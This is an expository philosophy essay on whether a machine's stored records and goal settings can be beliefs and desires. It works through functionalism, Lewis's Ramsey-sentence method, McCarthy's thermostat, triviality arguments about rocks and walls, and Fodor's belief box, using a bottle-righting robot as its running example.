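# Can Memory, Databases and Sensors Give a Machine Beliefs and Desires?

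## What it means for a stored state to be a belief or a desire

Beliefs and desires are the mental states people cite most often to explain what somebody did. A woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. People explain computers in the same way, saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, or that a satellite navigator "thinks" the car is on the motorway when it is on the road alongside. Most would, if pressed, call this a figure of speech, but some philosophers think it could be literally true. On their view, a machine that keeps a record of its surroundings, holds a goal and acts on the two together may have beliefs and desires in the same sense as a person, though much simpler ones. Whether they are right depends on what a belief or a desire is.

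### Being about something

A belief about rain is about something. Most things are not about anything in this way. A puddle, for example, is not about the rain that made it. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, and they call a mental state that has it an *intentional state*. The word misleads many newcomers because intending to do something is only one intentional state among many, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out early on. Fearing a wasp is another. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. He was also puzzled that a thought can be about something that does not exist, as when people admire Sherlock Holmes.

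The *content* of an intentional state is what it represents or aims at, which English usually puts in a clause beginning with "that". One farmer hopes that it will rain tomorrow, while a neighbour with cut hay lying in the field fears that it will. The two states have the same content but differ in kind. Showing that a state is the belief that it will rain therefore requires showing both that it is a belief and that it is about rain.

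Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when the state and the world disagree. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a shopping list. A customer fills a bag from the list, while a detective follows and writes down everything that goes into the bag. The two lists may match word for word, but if the detective's list differs from what is in the bag, the detective should correct the list, whereas a customer who finds the wrong things in the bag should correct the shopping. John Searle later described beliefs and desires as having opposite *directions of fit*. A belief, like the detective's list, should change to match the world, whereas a person with a desire, like the customer, tries to change the world to match it. This is also why beliefs are true or false while desires, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, are satisfied or unsatisfied.

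### Roles and what fills them

According to *functionalism*, an influential family of theories, it does not matter what a belief is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the view that what makes something a mental state of a given type is how it functions in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. Similarly, a spring-loaded bar and a tray of glue are both mousetraps because they catch mice, even though they are made of different things.

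Applying this idea to minds requires three terms. The *functional role* of a state is its typical causes and effects, including its links to inputs, behaviour and other states of the same system. The *realiser* is the physical or computational state that plays that role in a particular case, as the glue does in one trap and the spring in the other. *Multiple realisation* means that different realisers can play the same role. Pain is the standard example. Bodily injury tends to cause it, and it tends to cause wincing, anxiety and a wish for it to stop. Suppose that some type of nerve activity plays this role in humans. If pain were identical to that nerve activity, a creature without it could not be in pain, however the creature behaved and however its internal states were related. Functionalists find that too narrow. They say that a Martian with silicon states that have the right causes and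 effects is in pain.

On a rough account, beliefs come from perception or from inference from other beliefs, desires bear some relation to the goals and needs of whoever has them, and the two together lead to action. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who desires an outcome and believes that a certain act will bring it about will, other things being equal, do that act. Neither state has a characteristic behaviour of its own. Two people may both believe that it will rain, for example, but the one who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, while the one who likes singing in the rain may leave it behind.

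### A robot that sets bottles upright

A simple machine makes it easier to see what would and would not count as a belief or desire under functionalism. Christian List and Philip Pettit, philosophers who study how companies and states can act as agents, used a small robot as their motivating example in *Group Agency* (2011), and Pettit describes it again in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). The robot's one purpose is to keep the objects on a table top upright. Its receptors continually scan the surface for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side, and it uses wheels, grasping mechanisms and levers to reach the fallen object and stand it up.

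Pettit compares the robot with a sunflower, which also reliably brings about a result by keeping its face to the sun. He thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent. It responds to only one kind of variation, the angle of the sun. The robot has to handle bottles of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and in different directions, and no single movement will work for all of them. So something in the robot has to change with the particular case and then shape what the robot does. Pettit calls whatever does this a representation, and adds that for the purpose at hand it may be of almost any kind.

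Suppose the robot has a camera, an arm and a computer whose memory has two sections. The *belief store* holds a record of how each bottle is positioned, and one record currently reads "bottle 3 is on its side". The *goal store* holds a single entry, "all bottles upright". These names don't settle whether the robot has beliefs or desires, since a programmer's label does not make a record a belief. Several times a second, the program takes an image from the camera, works out how each bottle is positioned, overwrites the records and compares them with the goal. If a record conflicts with the goal, the program computes a path for the arm, which grips the bottle and lifts it upright. After the next image, the record reads "bottle 3 is upright", and the arm stops because the records no longer conflict with the goal.

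Anscombe's two lists have counterparts in this machine. When the record for bottle 3 doesn't match a new image, the program changes the record. When the record doesn't match the goal, the program moves the bottle, leaving the goal unchanged and updating the record only after the bottle has moved. Like the belief about rain, the record doesn't determine any movement by itself. If the goal were changed to "all bottles on their sides", the same entry that had made the arm move, "bottle 3 is on its side", would now keep it still.

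Pettit also describes two ways the robot can go wrong. Odd lighting can mislead it about an object's position, which he classes as an epistemic failure. In the version with a belief store, this means the store holds a false record. The robot can also knock a glass off the edge of the table while reaching for it, which he classes as a practical failure. In that case the goal goes unmet even if the record was accurate.

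List and Pettit generalise from the robot to three conditions for being an agent. In the version that List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives, an intentional agent has

- representational states, which encode how things are;
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be;
- the ability to act on its surroundings under the guidance of both, pursuing its goals in the light of its representations.

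List gives the example of someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The robot seems to meet the same conditions, since it has a belief store, a goal store, and a program and arm that connect these stores to the table.

We can't yet conclude that the robot has beliefs. List puts "beliefs" and "desires" in inverted commas when stating the conditions, which matters because a state can represent something, as a map or a fuel gauge does, without obviously being a belief. Pettit moves from representations and goals to beliefs and desires in a single sentence, restating the point in what he calls "familiar Humean terms", after David Hume. That is harmless in a paper about companies, but here the question is whether a machine's representations and goals are beliefs and desires.

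Philosophers also disagree about whether every machine this simple is an agent. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They see little reason to deny some agency even to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty, provided that we keep its limits in view. The bottle robot would rank below the vacuum cleaner on learning, because it doesn't improve with practice. List, who is concerned with machines that make high-stakes decisions, is more reluctant to count robotic floor cleaners and similar systems as agents, and suggests that some might be better viewed as advanced tools. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a scale with no fixed threshold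 is compatible with both. But deciding whether to call the bottle robot an agent would not settle whether its entry "bottle 3 is on its side" is a belief.

### The argument, and two places to resist it

The case for saying that it could be, or that a similar entry in some better machine could be, has four steps.

1. To believe or desire something is to be in a state that plays a certain functional role.
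2. Any state with the right causes and effects can play that role, whatever it is made of.
3. Records, goal settings, sensors and outputs can give a machine states with those causes and effects.
4. So a machine can believe and desire.

Step 1 is functionalism. Step 2 adds multiple realisation, which follows from step 1 as long as the description of the role mentions no particular material. Someone who holds that beliefs are a type of brain state will reject step 2, but only because they have already rejected step 1. Step 3 is a claim about engineering. The conclusion is only about what some machine could do, so a person could accept all four steps and still deny that the bottle robot, or any machine yet built, believes anything.

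The answer matters outside philosophy, for questions of law, responsibility and welfare. Legal cases often depend on what somebody knew. If a company's software has recorded a product fault but no employee has read the record, a court may have to decide whether the company knew of the fault, and it would help to have a view on whether anything in the software could count as knowledge. List argues that artificial systems could under certain conditions be responsible moral agents, but intentional agency is only the first requirement. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers engineer them to be moral agents or if some arrangement transfers the liability to others. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, starts from List and Pettit's conditions and extends rights to artificial agents that meet further tests. Some philosophers hold that a life goes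 well to the extent that it satisfies the desires of the one who lives it. On that view, a machine with real desires might be worse off when people thwart them. List reserves any stronger moral status for systems with phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be them, and regards the prospect as very hypothetical.

Those who reject the conclusion can do so at step 3. They may accept that beliefs are whatever plays the belief role but deny that an entry in memory plays it. A copy of "bottle 3 is on its side" on a backup disk that no program reads plainly does not, because it has no effect on anything. The record the robot uses comes closer, but it does less than a person's belief about the same bottle. The person may infer that wine is running onto the carpet, wonder who knocked the bottle over, and drop the belief if a friend says it is only a trick of the light.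 The robot's record leads only to a movement of the arm, and a friend cannot correct it because only the camera can change it. If belief requires a state that responds to evidence in general and combines with other beliefs to yield new ones, the robot's record does not qualify. An engineer can try to add the abilities that such an objection identifies as missing.

Objections to step 1 are different because engineering cannot answer them. An objector can accept every causal fact about the machine, or any improved version of it, and still deny that it has beliefs. One reason goes back to the shopping list. The marks on the paper mean milk only because the shopper uses them that way. Philosophers say that the marks have *derived* intentionality, borrowed from people whose thoughts have *original* intentionality. Perhaps "bottle 3" in the belief store is likewise about a bottle only because a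 programmer decided that it should be. A better camera or a bigger memory would not answer this objection, because it would only add more causes and effects. Other objectors at step 1 say that the machine lacks consciousness, or the ability to defend one's beliefs with reasons.

The argument is harder to assess than its four short steps suggest, because defining the role in a way that answers one of the two objections strengthens the other. Suppose that a belief need only be a state that varies with the surroundings and helps to steer behaviour towards a goal. Then step 3 is easy to defend, but a thermostat also qualifies, with a reading of 15 degrees as its belief and a setting of 25 as its desire, and many people will take that as proof that step 1 is false. If the role also requires inference, sensitivity to all sorts of evidence and a large stock of other beliefs, step 1 is far more plausible,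 but the thermostat no longer qualifies, and very probably neither does the robot with its bottles.

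## How a belief or desire is defined by its causes and effects

It is hard to tell whether the robot's record plays the role of a belief when that role is described only loosely, such as "comes from perception and helps to guide action". Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define such roles precisely enough to check a particular machine against them. Hilary Putnam was one of the first to try, and he took the form of his definition from the theory of computation.

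### States in a machine table

A *machine table* lists a finite number of states, inputs and outputs. For each combination of state and input, it gives an output and the next state. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) uses the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels, worth five cents, and dimes, worth ten.

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nickel goes in | No output; go to S2 | A Coke; go to S1 |
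| A dime goes in | A Coke; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

The table defines S1 and S2 only by their relations to coins, Cokes and each other, so gears or circuits could realise them. A customer might say that the machine is waiting for ten cents in S1 and for five in S2. On the crudest version of the view, S1 is the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel, though Block adds that no functionalist would claim this of a Coke machine. The serious version holds that the mental states of people and animals are states in a table of the same form but immensely larger.

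Putnam made that claim in 1967, in a paper later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). His tables give the probability of each next state and each movement. He required the sense organs and motor organs to be specified physically, but the states could be anything that stood in the right relations. His example was pain, not belief, though he thought any creature capable of pain would need something like a ranking of outcomes and something like an ability to learn from experience. He offered this as a better empirical hypothesis than the theory that every mental state is a type of brain state. That theory would be false if mammals and octopuses shared even one mental state, such as hunger, that had a different physical basis in each.

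The table represents beliefs poorly, because a machine is in exactly one table state at a time. Suppose the bottle robot keeps records on three bottles, each either upright or on its side, and has two possible goals, "all bottles upright" and "all bottles on their sides". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. None of them is the belief that bottle 3 is on its side. Eight of the sixteen include that record, and the belief would have to be whatever those eight have in common, but the table has no entry for that. With twenty bottles there would be more than two million states, although the robot would still hold only twenty records and a goal.

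In 1972 Block and Fodor raised the same difficulty about people. What someone does at a given moment may depend on both what they are feeling and what they are thinking, but a single automaton cannot be in two of its states at once. They suggested instead a set of automata that run in parallel and communicate. For the robot, this would mean a small automaton for each bottle and another for the goal, so the record for bottle 3 would be a state in its own right. Any such set has an equivalent single automaton, but Block and Fodor deny that both could be the best description of the same creature.

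They also pointed out that most beliefs are standing conditions. We say that someone "is speaking French" as well as "speaks French", but we don't say that someone "is believing that P". A table state, however, is always one that the machine can be in at some moment, as someone can be speaking French. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, adds that there may be no upper limit on the number of things a person could believe, in which case nobody could list the states one by one. Even a complete list would leave out the connection between believing that John loves Mary and believing that Mary loves John.

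### Lewis's method

Because table states are total states, most functionalists have moved to a different kind of definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to David Lewis. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) introduces it with a story about a detective in a country house, who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand the story because it would be almost the same if it began "There exist X, Y and Z such that". If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the listeners can deduce that X is Plum, rather than choosing to identify the two for the sake of simplicity.

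Lewis proposes treating "belief", "desire" and "pain" like the detective's X, Y and Z. The theory that introduces these terms is common-sense psychology, which consists of the platitudes about mental states that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Three platitudes are enough to show how the method applies to the robot.

1. Seeing bottle 3 lying down causes the belief that bottle 3 is on its side, and seeing it upright ends that belief.
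2. This belief and the desire that all bottles be upright together cause the arm to lift bottle 3, and neither does so alone.
3. The desire stays the same whether the bottles in view are standing or lying.

Here "seeing" must mean only that the bottle is in front of a working camera, since otherwise a mental term would slip in among the inputs. Joined by "and", the platitudes make one long sentence, the theory T(belief, desire, inputs, outputs). The next step is to put a variable in place of each mental term, x for the belief and y for the desire, while leaving the words for inputs and outputs alone. Putting "there exist" in front gives what philosophers call the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory, after Frank Ramsey:

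∃x ∃y T(x, y, inputs, outputs)

In words, there are states x and y such that bottle 3 lying on its side in front of the camera causes x, and bottle 3 standing upright there ends x; x and y together cause the arm to lift bottle 3, but neither does so alone; and y stays the same however the bottles in view are placed. This description contains no mental words. The robot believes that bottle 3 is on its side if there are such an x and y and the robot is in x. It desires that all bottles be upright if there are such an x and y and it is in y. Because the second platitude mentions both the belief and the desire, defining either one first would have been circular. The Ramsey sentence avoids this by defining them together.

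The robot meets the conditions when x is the entry "bottle 3 is on its side" in the belief store, or more exactly the pattern of charge in the memory chip that realises it, and y is the setting in the goal store. The program updates the entry to match the camera's images, moves the arm only when the entry and the setting conflict, and never changes the setting. So the entry is the belief and the setting is the desire, by the same reasoning that identified X as Plum.

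This definition of the desire is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the arm has its own power switch, and let y be the switch's being on. The record and the switch together cause the arm to lift bottle 3, neither does so alone, and the switch stays on whichever way the bottles lie. The record and the switch also need the goal setting to produce this effect, but the record and the goal setting likewise need the switch. So the goal setting and the switch's being on both satisfy the definition. Lewis holds that a theory of this sort implies that exactly one set of things fits it. If two fit equally well, its terms fail to name anything, just as "the moon of Mars" fails because Mars has two. By this standard, the three platitudes do not define a desire. Block makes a similar point with a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. A machine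 with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recorded "ouch" could satisfy the theory's Ramsey sentence without feeling anything.

A fourth platitude is that if the robot had the opposite desire, that all bottles be on their sides, the arm would lay down the ones that were standing. This rules out the switch, because turning it off only stops the arm. A lever with two working positions, one for standing bottles up and one for laying them down, would pass the test with this platitude added, but such a lever is arguably just a mechanical goal store.

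Lewis would add many more platitudes and state them in general terms. He treats belief as one relation that people can have to any number of propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. A platitude about the robot would begin "for any bottle and any position", so one sentence would cover every record the robot can hold. This answers Block's worry about an endless list and allows many beliefs to be present at once.

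It is hard to say how many of the platitudes a machine must satisfy. Lewis doesn't require all of them, because some may be false. He requires only that a set of states fit most of the theory, and fit it better than any other set does. A detective who says an event happened at 11:17 when it happened at 11:37 has still named the murderers. But the fit must be near enough, an idea that Lewis says is easy to understand and hard to analyse. People infer obvious consequences from their beliefs and tell one another what they think, and the bottle robot does neither. People will disagree about how close the robot comes to fitting the theory, depending on how central they think these abilities are.

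### McCarthy's criteria

John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced a predicate B(s, p) in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). It is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. The machine need not contain the sentence in any form. An engineer could describe a device's beliefs in English even if the device has never stored a word, just as people describe the beliefs of dogs.

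Here s is the state of the whole machine, but B avoids the earlier problem with total states because it can pair one state with many sentences. For the robot, B(s, "bottle 3 is on its side") would be true in eight of the sixteen states, and in each of those eight, B would also be true of sentences about the other two bottles.

McCarthy gives criteria for judging a proposed B, since he does not think a general formula can pick out the right B for every machine. The beliefs it assigns should include some of their own obvious consequences and be as consistent as possible. They should change in a reasonable way, through inference, observation or messages the machine receives, and not too fast. Some of them should express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", and the more of the machine's behaviour we can explain as doing what it believes will achieve those goals, the better. If the machine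 makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. If B1 ascribes only some of the beliefs that B2 does and still accounts for all the outputs and changes of state, we should prefer B1. By this criterion, we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone, because it neither changes nor behaves.

McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat. Its B covers three sentences.

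| Temperature | What the thermostat believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A degree below the setting | "The room is too cold" | Turns the heat on |
| Within the two-degree band | "The room is OK" | Leaves the heat as it is |
| A degree above the setting | "The room is too hot" | Turns the heat off |

McCarthy also ascribes to the thermostat the goal "The room should be OK". Its beliefs never contradict one another, since it has only one at a time. They come from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. For economy, McCarthy ascribes nothing more to it, so on his account the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on and does not believe that it believes anything.

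He admits that the example is partly a provocation, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning belief. He finds talk of belief more useful for diagnosing faults. When it was too hot upstairs in his own house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat falsely believed that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither thermostat was wrong. A stuck valve had kept the system from shutting off the hot water. Asking what each device believed narrowed the search before anyone opened a casing, and he thinks the same method often works for large programs, even when the person debugging them has the full program listing.

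That is evidence that ascribing beliefs can be useful, which is weaker than evidence that the beliefs exist. McCarthy holds that an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person. But saying that a person believes the room is too cold usually implies that she could be persuaded otherwise and that she might put on a jumper, while saying it of a thermostat implies only that the heat will come on.

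More than one version of B may also fit the same machine. McCarthy compares choosing B with solving a cryptogram. A long coded message almost never has two different solutions that both make sense, although a very short one may have several. Where reasonable versions of B disagree, he credits a machine only with the beliefs common to all of them. He expects no serious rivals to the best version of B for systems of practical interest, and he may well be right about a program with thousands of interlocking states. But a thermostat is simple enough to allow several interpretations, like a very short cryptogram. "The sensor is too cold" accounts for its behaviour as well as "The room is too cold" does. If both versions are reasonable, then by McCarthy's rule it is doubtful that the thermostat has a belief about the room.

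### Common sense or science

Lewis takes the belief role from what everybody knows. Other functionalists, among them Fodor, take it from scientific psychology, and Block calls their view *psychofunctionalism*. Both can use the same method of definition, but they apply it to different theories, with different inputs and outputs. Common-sense definitions have to use inputs and outputs that people can observe, such as a bottle within view or a moving hand, while scientific ones can mention signals in particular nerves.

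Block argues that each choice goes wrong differently. He calls a theory *liberal* if it ascribes mental states to things that have none, and *chauvinist* if it denies them to things that have them. To show that common-sense roles are too liberal, he imagines a human-looking body with a hollow head full of little men. Nerves from the eyes and ears light lamps on a wall, and a card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only task is to press output button 191 and change the card to M if lamp 17 lights while the card shows G. With enough men, each following one such rule, the body realises the same machine table as a normal human. In a second version, a billion people in China do the work by two-way radio for an hour, with satellites showing the state instead of a card.

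The argument in *Troubles with Functionalism* rests on the doubt that such a system has a mind. As Block says, the doubt is strongest about experience, since it is hard to accept that there is anything it is like to be a billion people with radios. It is weaker about belief. During that hour the system would register a chair in its path, walk round it, and change course if someone moved it. A person who is certain that the system feels nothing might still hesitate to say that it has no belief about where the chair is. Calling a theory liberal also assumes a view about who has beliefs, which is what is in dispute when the system is a machine. Block accepts that such intuitions are fallible, and argues only that this one should stand unless there is independent reason to think that the system has a mind.

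Psychofunctionalists can more easily exclude the hollow head, because its inner workings differ from ours. But the more of human psychology they include in the role, the fewer creatures will fit it. Human memories fade, and people recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. If regularities like these helped to define belief, neither a robot whose records never faded nor a Martian with a perfect memory would have beliefs. Block thinks no version of functionalism can avoid both faults.

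Block describes one person who says "damn" after stubbing a toe and another who says "darn". If every difference in output counts, their pains differ, and so do the desires and beliefs connected with them, until the two people have almost no mental states in common. To avoid this result, functionalists must say which causes and effects matter to a belief and which are incidental, and they cannot rely on a formal method to decide this. Putnam hoped for scientific psychological laws that hold across species. A definition of belief based on such laws would not require memories to fade, but it could still require inference and sensitivity to evidence, and a machine could in principle satisfy it.

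### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Another objection is that the roles are too easy to fill, whatever they include. Putnam remarked in 1967 that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. By 1988 he had turned against functionalism, and in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* he tried to prove the much stronger claim that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

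We can group a rock's physical states so that the rock runs an automaton that simply alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Between 12:00 and 12:07, it passes through one range of states in the first minute, s1, another in the second, s2, and so on up to s7. If we define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. When a is matched with A and b with B, the rock has run the automaton. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, over any length of time, so if having a mind were only a matter of realising such an automaton, the rock would have a mind.

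Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly argues that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall is running every other program as well, including any that the brain runs.

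Chalmers objects that the rock only happens to go through the right sequence. To implement an automaton in which A leads to B, a system must go into a state corresponding to B whenever it is in one corresponding to A, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that corresponds to neither. The requirement also covers states that do not occur during the run. If the automaton's table includes a rule that C leads to D, the rock must be such that it would have gone into D if it had been in C, and Putnam's construction does not specify which condition of the rock counts as C. The rock matches only the record of a single run, whereas the robot's program would have written a different entry if bottle 3 had been standing.

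Chalmers goes on to show that this reply is not enough by itself. Suppose that one part of the rock works as a clock, going reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and another part works as a dial, staying wherever it is set. The automaton's states that never came up can then be paired with clock readings at other settings of the dial. Every required "if it had been in C" statement is then true, so the rock does implement every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that the problem lies with this kind of automaton. It can only go through a fixed series of states and perhaps repeat it, like a wind-up toy, so it was never a plausible description of a mind.

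When an automaton has inputs, what it does next can depend on them. Putnam did not claim that a rock realises automata with inputs and outputs, and he accepted that inputs and outputs cannot be paired with physical events as freely as inner states can. The robot's camera and arm provide its inputs and outputs, and its Ramsey sentence refers to a bottle lying in view and an arm lifting it. A wall or a rock cannot lift a bottle, so it fails this definition however its inner states are paired with the robot's.

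Putnam's second argument concerns systems that do have the right inputs and outputs. He claimed that such a system realises every automaton with the same pattern of inputs and outputs, so functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave. Chalmers objects, as before, that nothing in Putnam's construction ensures that the system would have changed state correctly if the inputs had been different. But he finds that the argument can be repaired by adding a dial and a memory that only lists the system's past inputs. For example, suppose one machine prints zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints zero anyway. With the dial and memory added, the first machine implements the second by the definition so far, though it never tests a number. Requiring real inputs and outputs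 therefore rules out the wall but puts almost no constraint on what happens inside the machine.

Chalmers therefore constrains the system's internal structure. A state of his *combinatorial state automaton* is a row of parts, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The robot's row would be [bottle 1, bottle 2, bottle 3, goal]. The rules determine each part's next value from the input and the present values of all the parts, and they must hold for every combination, including those that never occur. Cheating is still possible in principle, but each part would then have to record the previous values of all the parts, so a system with three parts would triple in size at every step. After a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

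So nothing anyone is likely to come across will have the structure of the robot's two stores by accident. Chalmers still considers the problem open. He thinks the impossibly large systems should not count as implementations either, and suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but he does not work out what that means. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, because many real computers move an item around in memory and track it with a pointer. A robot with an ordinary operating system might fail his test for that reason alone.

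Searle had already granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably stop the wall from counting as running WordStar. But he thought it would miss the deeper problem that nothing is a symbol or a computation unless somebody treats it as one. Chalmers replies that an observer may choose which automaton to ask about, but whether the wall implements that automaton is a matter of fact. He seems right about the causal structure, though his reply does not show that the robot's entry is a symbol for a bottle.

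Sprevak (2012), in *Three challenges to Chalmers on computational implementation*, argues that Chalmers's account of implementation is not general enough, leaves certain key relations unclear and does not block the triviality arguments. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues instead that implementation need not be trivial even if every physical system implements every computation, because what we ascribe to a system when we say that it computes something depends on the context.

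Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, raises a more modest worry that applies to machines like the robot. The theories that keep rocks from computing everything still allow a single system to implement several different complex automata at once without violating the laws of nature. Chalmers accepts this for a computer running two programs, and would accept two minds there. A rival description of the robot would have to fit the same bottles in front of the camera and the same movements of the arm, which rules out many candidates but perhaps not all but one.

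## How a record in memory can work as a belief

A belief usually outlasts the perception that produced it. Someone who sees a bottle fall over and then goes to answer the door still believes that the bottle is on its side. They may hurry back because of this belief, and they will give it up if they find that somebody has stood the bottle up. So far, the bottle robot's records have hardly worked this way, because the program overwrites them with every image. Suppose an engineer changes the design so that the camera turns on a mount and covers only half the table at a time, and the program keeps each record until there is a reason to change it and uses a few rules to derive new records from old ones.

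### The life of one record

At ten o'clock the camera photographs the left half of the table. The program finds the outline of bottle 3, calculates that its long axis is 4 degrees from the horizontal, and writes "bottle 3 is on its side" in the belief store. If the program wrote this no matter what was in front of the camera, the entry would lack the causes of a belief. A single mistake caused by odd lighting would not disqualify it, because the requirement concerns how such entries usually come about.

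The camera then turns to the right half of the table, where the arm is working on bottle 1. For the next eight seconds the robot receives no information about bottle 3, and the record is the only thing in the robot that still depends on how that bottle was lying. If the record vanished when the camera turned away, it would be more like a glimpse than a belief.

When the arm is free, the program searches the store for bottles that are not upright, and finds bottles 2 and 3. Records in a log file that the program writes but never reads would not work as beliefs. But the program may never consult a record that does work as a belief, as long as it would find the record if it needed it. People also have plenty of beliefs that they never use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice.

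The store also contains "bottle 3 has no stopper" and "a bottle that is on its side and has no stopper leaks". From these and the record of the bottle's position, the program derives a new entry, "bottle 3 is leaking". The original robot could not make such inferences. Human vision also has states that carry information but take no part in ordinary inference. It works out distances partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes, but nobody can use those differences as premises, or even report them. The philosopher Stephen Stich called such states *subdoxastic*, roughly "below belief".

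The arm goes to bottle 3 first, even though bottle 2 is nearer, because bottle 2 has a stopper and the engineer has ranked spills as worse than fallen bottles. Here the record affects the arm because of its content. It could also affect the arm in ways that have nothing to do with belief. If the memory were nearly full, for example, the record might slow the arm down, but so would any other entry of the same length.

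After the lift, a new image shows bottle 3 standing, and the program replaces the record. An entry that stayed the same whatever the camera showed would be more like a fixed assumption than a belief. People do keep beliefs despite good evidence against them, so it would be too strict to require that a belief always change in response to such evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grace Helton requires only that the believer have the capacity to update the belief rationally. The robot has that capacity for the positions of bottles but not for the general statement about leaks, which nothing in the program can change.

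The same encyclopedia lists four causal relations that functionalists often treat as characteristic of belief. Three link belief with perception, inference and action, and the extended robot has simple versions of them. The fourth is that people tend to say what they believe when they are sincere, which the robot cannot do because it has no speech. Brian Loar, one of the few philosophers to work out such a list in detail, put more weight on perception and action than on inference and assertion. By that standard, even the original robot was closer to having beliefs than its lack of inference might suggest.

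### Fodor's belief box

Jerry Fodor thought that human beliefs work much as the robot's records do. According to his *representational theory*, a person believes that p when they have a mental representation that means p and plays a belief-like role. The representation must be available for relevant inferences and for working out how to get what the person wants. Philosophers often say that such a person has a sentence meaning p in their "belief box", a metaphor for this way of using the sentence.

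The robot's belief store is a real stretch of memory, but it is a belief box because of how the program uses its entries, not because of its location. Suppose somebody copies the entry "bottle 3 is on its side" into other parts of the memory. In the goal store, it would make the arm lay the bottle down. In a work area where the program plans for possible accidents, it would be a supposition that the program deletes after finishing the plan. The program treats the sentence as a fact about the table only when it is in the belief store. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs in similar terms, as fixed points in deliberation. Engineers have built whole systems, called belief-desire-intention programs, on this kind of division between stores.

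Fodor also held that these representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that complex representations in such a language are built from simple ones, and that their meaning depends on the meaning of their parts. One of Fodor's reasons was that anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can normally also believe that Mary loves John. In the robot, "bottle 3 is left of bottle 1" and "bottle 1 is left of bottle 3" consist of the same parts, and a single rule about "left of" covers both. A machine could instead have one lamp that lights when bottle 3 is on its side and another that lights when bottle 3 is on its side and has no stopper. The lamps would carry the same information as the records, but they would have no parts in common, so the engineer would have to wire every inference separately.

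A similar view was standard in artificial intelligence. In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) described the prevailing view that a machine knows a fact if it encodes the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or if that sentence follows from others it encodes. He contrasted this with an approach that starts from how a machine's states are related to its surroundings. That approach bears on what gives a record its content.

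Replying to a reader who asked whether computers could know things, Rapaport (2014) tried out a still simpler idea, that a computer believes a true proposition if its database contains a representation of it. The computer could even believe that it has a belief, by storing both p and "I have p stored in my database". By Fodor's standard this condition is too weak, since a log file can contain both entries. In *Are machines able to have knowledge?* (Antony, Lipton and Sprevak 2006), Louise Antony requires databases and memory registers to be richly integrated with the machine's other states, above all its inputs and outputs. An entry about the robot's own records could meet that requirement. If the program found that it had no record for bottle 4 and turned the camera to look for it, information about what was in the store would help determine what the robot did.

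### Beliefs without a record

People seem to believe far more than they could store. Eric Schwitzgebel, a critic of Fodor's approach, discusses the problem in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). If Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge, she presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Defenders of the belief box therefore distinguish *core* beliefs, which a person has stored, from *tacit* beliefs, which the person can quickly derive from them.

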